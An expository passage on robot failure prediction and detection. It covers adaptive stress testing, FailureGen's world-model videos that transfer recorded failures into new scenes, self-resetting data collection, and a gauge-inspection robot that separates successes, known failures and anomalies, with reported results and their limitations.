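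Engineers can search for failures in a simulator instead of writing a list of them. In adaptive stress testing, a search program controls the disturbances in each run, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. It learns from earlier runs which disturbances bring the system closer to failure, and it favors likely disturbances over far-fetched ones. If one in 100,000 ordinary simulated runs ends in a crash, collecting 30 crashes at random would take about 3 million runs. A search that finds a crash once in 100 runs would need about 3,000.

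Unlike a list of failure modes, such a search can find combinations that nobody thought of, but it varies only what the engineers allow it to vary. If the simulated pedestrians never carry mirrors, the search won't reveal how a mirror affects the car's perception. The search also distorts the mix of data, making crashes a thousand times more common in this example. A predictor trained on the results therefore needs ordinary runs as well, and engineers have to set its threshold using those ordinary runs.

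*FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) avoids the simulator's artificial look by using a world model, a network that generates video of what would follow from a given scene and movement. The robot's task is to pick up a reel of electronic parts, pass it from one arm to the other and stack it. The world model takes the robot's movements from a recorded failure and the opening image from a successful run, and generates a video of those movements in that scene. For example, the movements from a run in which the arm dropped a reel outside a bin produce a video of the arm dropping a blue reel onto the table.

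Transferred movements do not always cause the same failure, so a labelling system built on vision-language models describes what each video shows, and people check the labels. The researchers obtained 75 usable failure videos from 108 attempts, of which 69 showed the intended failure and six showed a different one. They trained one detector on 66 real runs and another on the same runs plus the generated videos.

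| Training data | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Real runs only | 28 of 36 | 5 of 41 |
| Real runs and generated videos | 33 of 36 | 0 of 41 |

Both numbers improved, which changing the threshold alone could not have achieved. The test is small, so the difference of five failures could partly be luck. Alarms raised while a failure was already under way also counted, so the test again measures detection.

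More importantly, the generated videos show kinds of failure that the robot had already experienced. All the failures in both training and testing were missed pickups, slips during pickup or drops during the handover. The method puts known failures into new scenes, which should help a predictor recognise a slip with an unfamiliar reel. It can only produce an unrecorded kind of failure by accident.

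A real robot has no such restriction, since its failures obey real physics whether or not anyone foresaw them. But running it causes wear, and someone has to reset the scene unless the robot can do so itself. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* describes an earlier project in which the robot reset its own scene to collect training data for a classifier of failure modes. It collected about 2,000 attempts in roughly two hours, less than four seconds for each. This approach suits short tasks with sturdy objects, because a robot cannot repair a smashed glass, and it captures only the failures that occur on the robot's own workbench.

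### Known failures and anomalies together

A system can use generated or recorded failures to cover the known cases and a model of success to flag the rest. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) combined the two in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, for a robot that reads gauges in offices and industrial sites. They wanted to separate three outcomes because each calls for a different response. After a success, the robot moves on. After a known failure, such as a pipe hiding part of the dial, it notes the gauge and comes back later. After an anomaly, such as a blurred image, it zooms in and tries again.

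One method uses two copies of a network that predicts the next video frame. The success model is trained on 14 videos of successes and the failure model on 14 videos of known failures, and each predicts well on videos like those it was trained on. A video's score under each model is the largest prediction error in the video. The video fits a model if its score is within that model's threshold, which is the 90th percentile of the model's scores on held-out videos of the kind it was trained on. A video that fits only the success model counts as a success, one that fits only the failure model as a known failure, and one that fits neither as an anomaly.

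With this rule, the system correctly identified 41 of 45 successes, 34 of 37 known failures and 48 of 53 anomalies, or about 91% of each. These are the best-balanced results from seven kinds of score and three thresholds, all compared on the same test videos, so the figures would probably be lower at a new site. Raising both thresholds to the 95th percentile reduced the share of correctly identified successes to 76%. The higher thresholds make both the success model and the failure model accept more successes, and the rule has no label for a video that fits both.

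The success model alone rejected 50 of the 53 anomalies, two more than the two models together. The combination found fewer because it labels a video an anomaly only if both models reject it. The two extra videos fitted the failure model, so they were counted as known failures. The other three fitted both models and received no label. Adding the failure model makes it possible to distinguish known failures from anomalies, but it puts a few anomalies in the wrong category.

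The success model's threshold is set at the 90th percentile, so it wrongly rejects about one success in ten. If the failure model also rejects one of these successes, the robot zooms in and looks again. Otherwise, it returns to the gauge later. Neither response does much harm here, but a robot that stopped a production line after every anomaly would need a threshold that produced far fewer false alarms.

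The study did not test unfamiliar scenes that the robot could handle, which cause success-only detectors the most trouble. All the anomalies were images with glare, shadow or blur in which the robot could not read the gauge. In practice, the system would probably classify many harmless unfamiliar scenes as anomalies. Engineers could then use a simple response for anomalies, such as a second look, and keep more demanding responses for failures they have seen before. But the anomalies would also include new failures, some of which need more than a second look.
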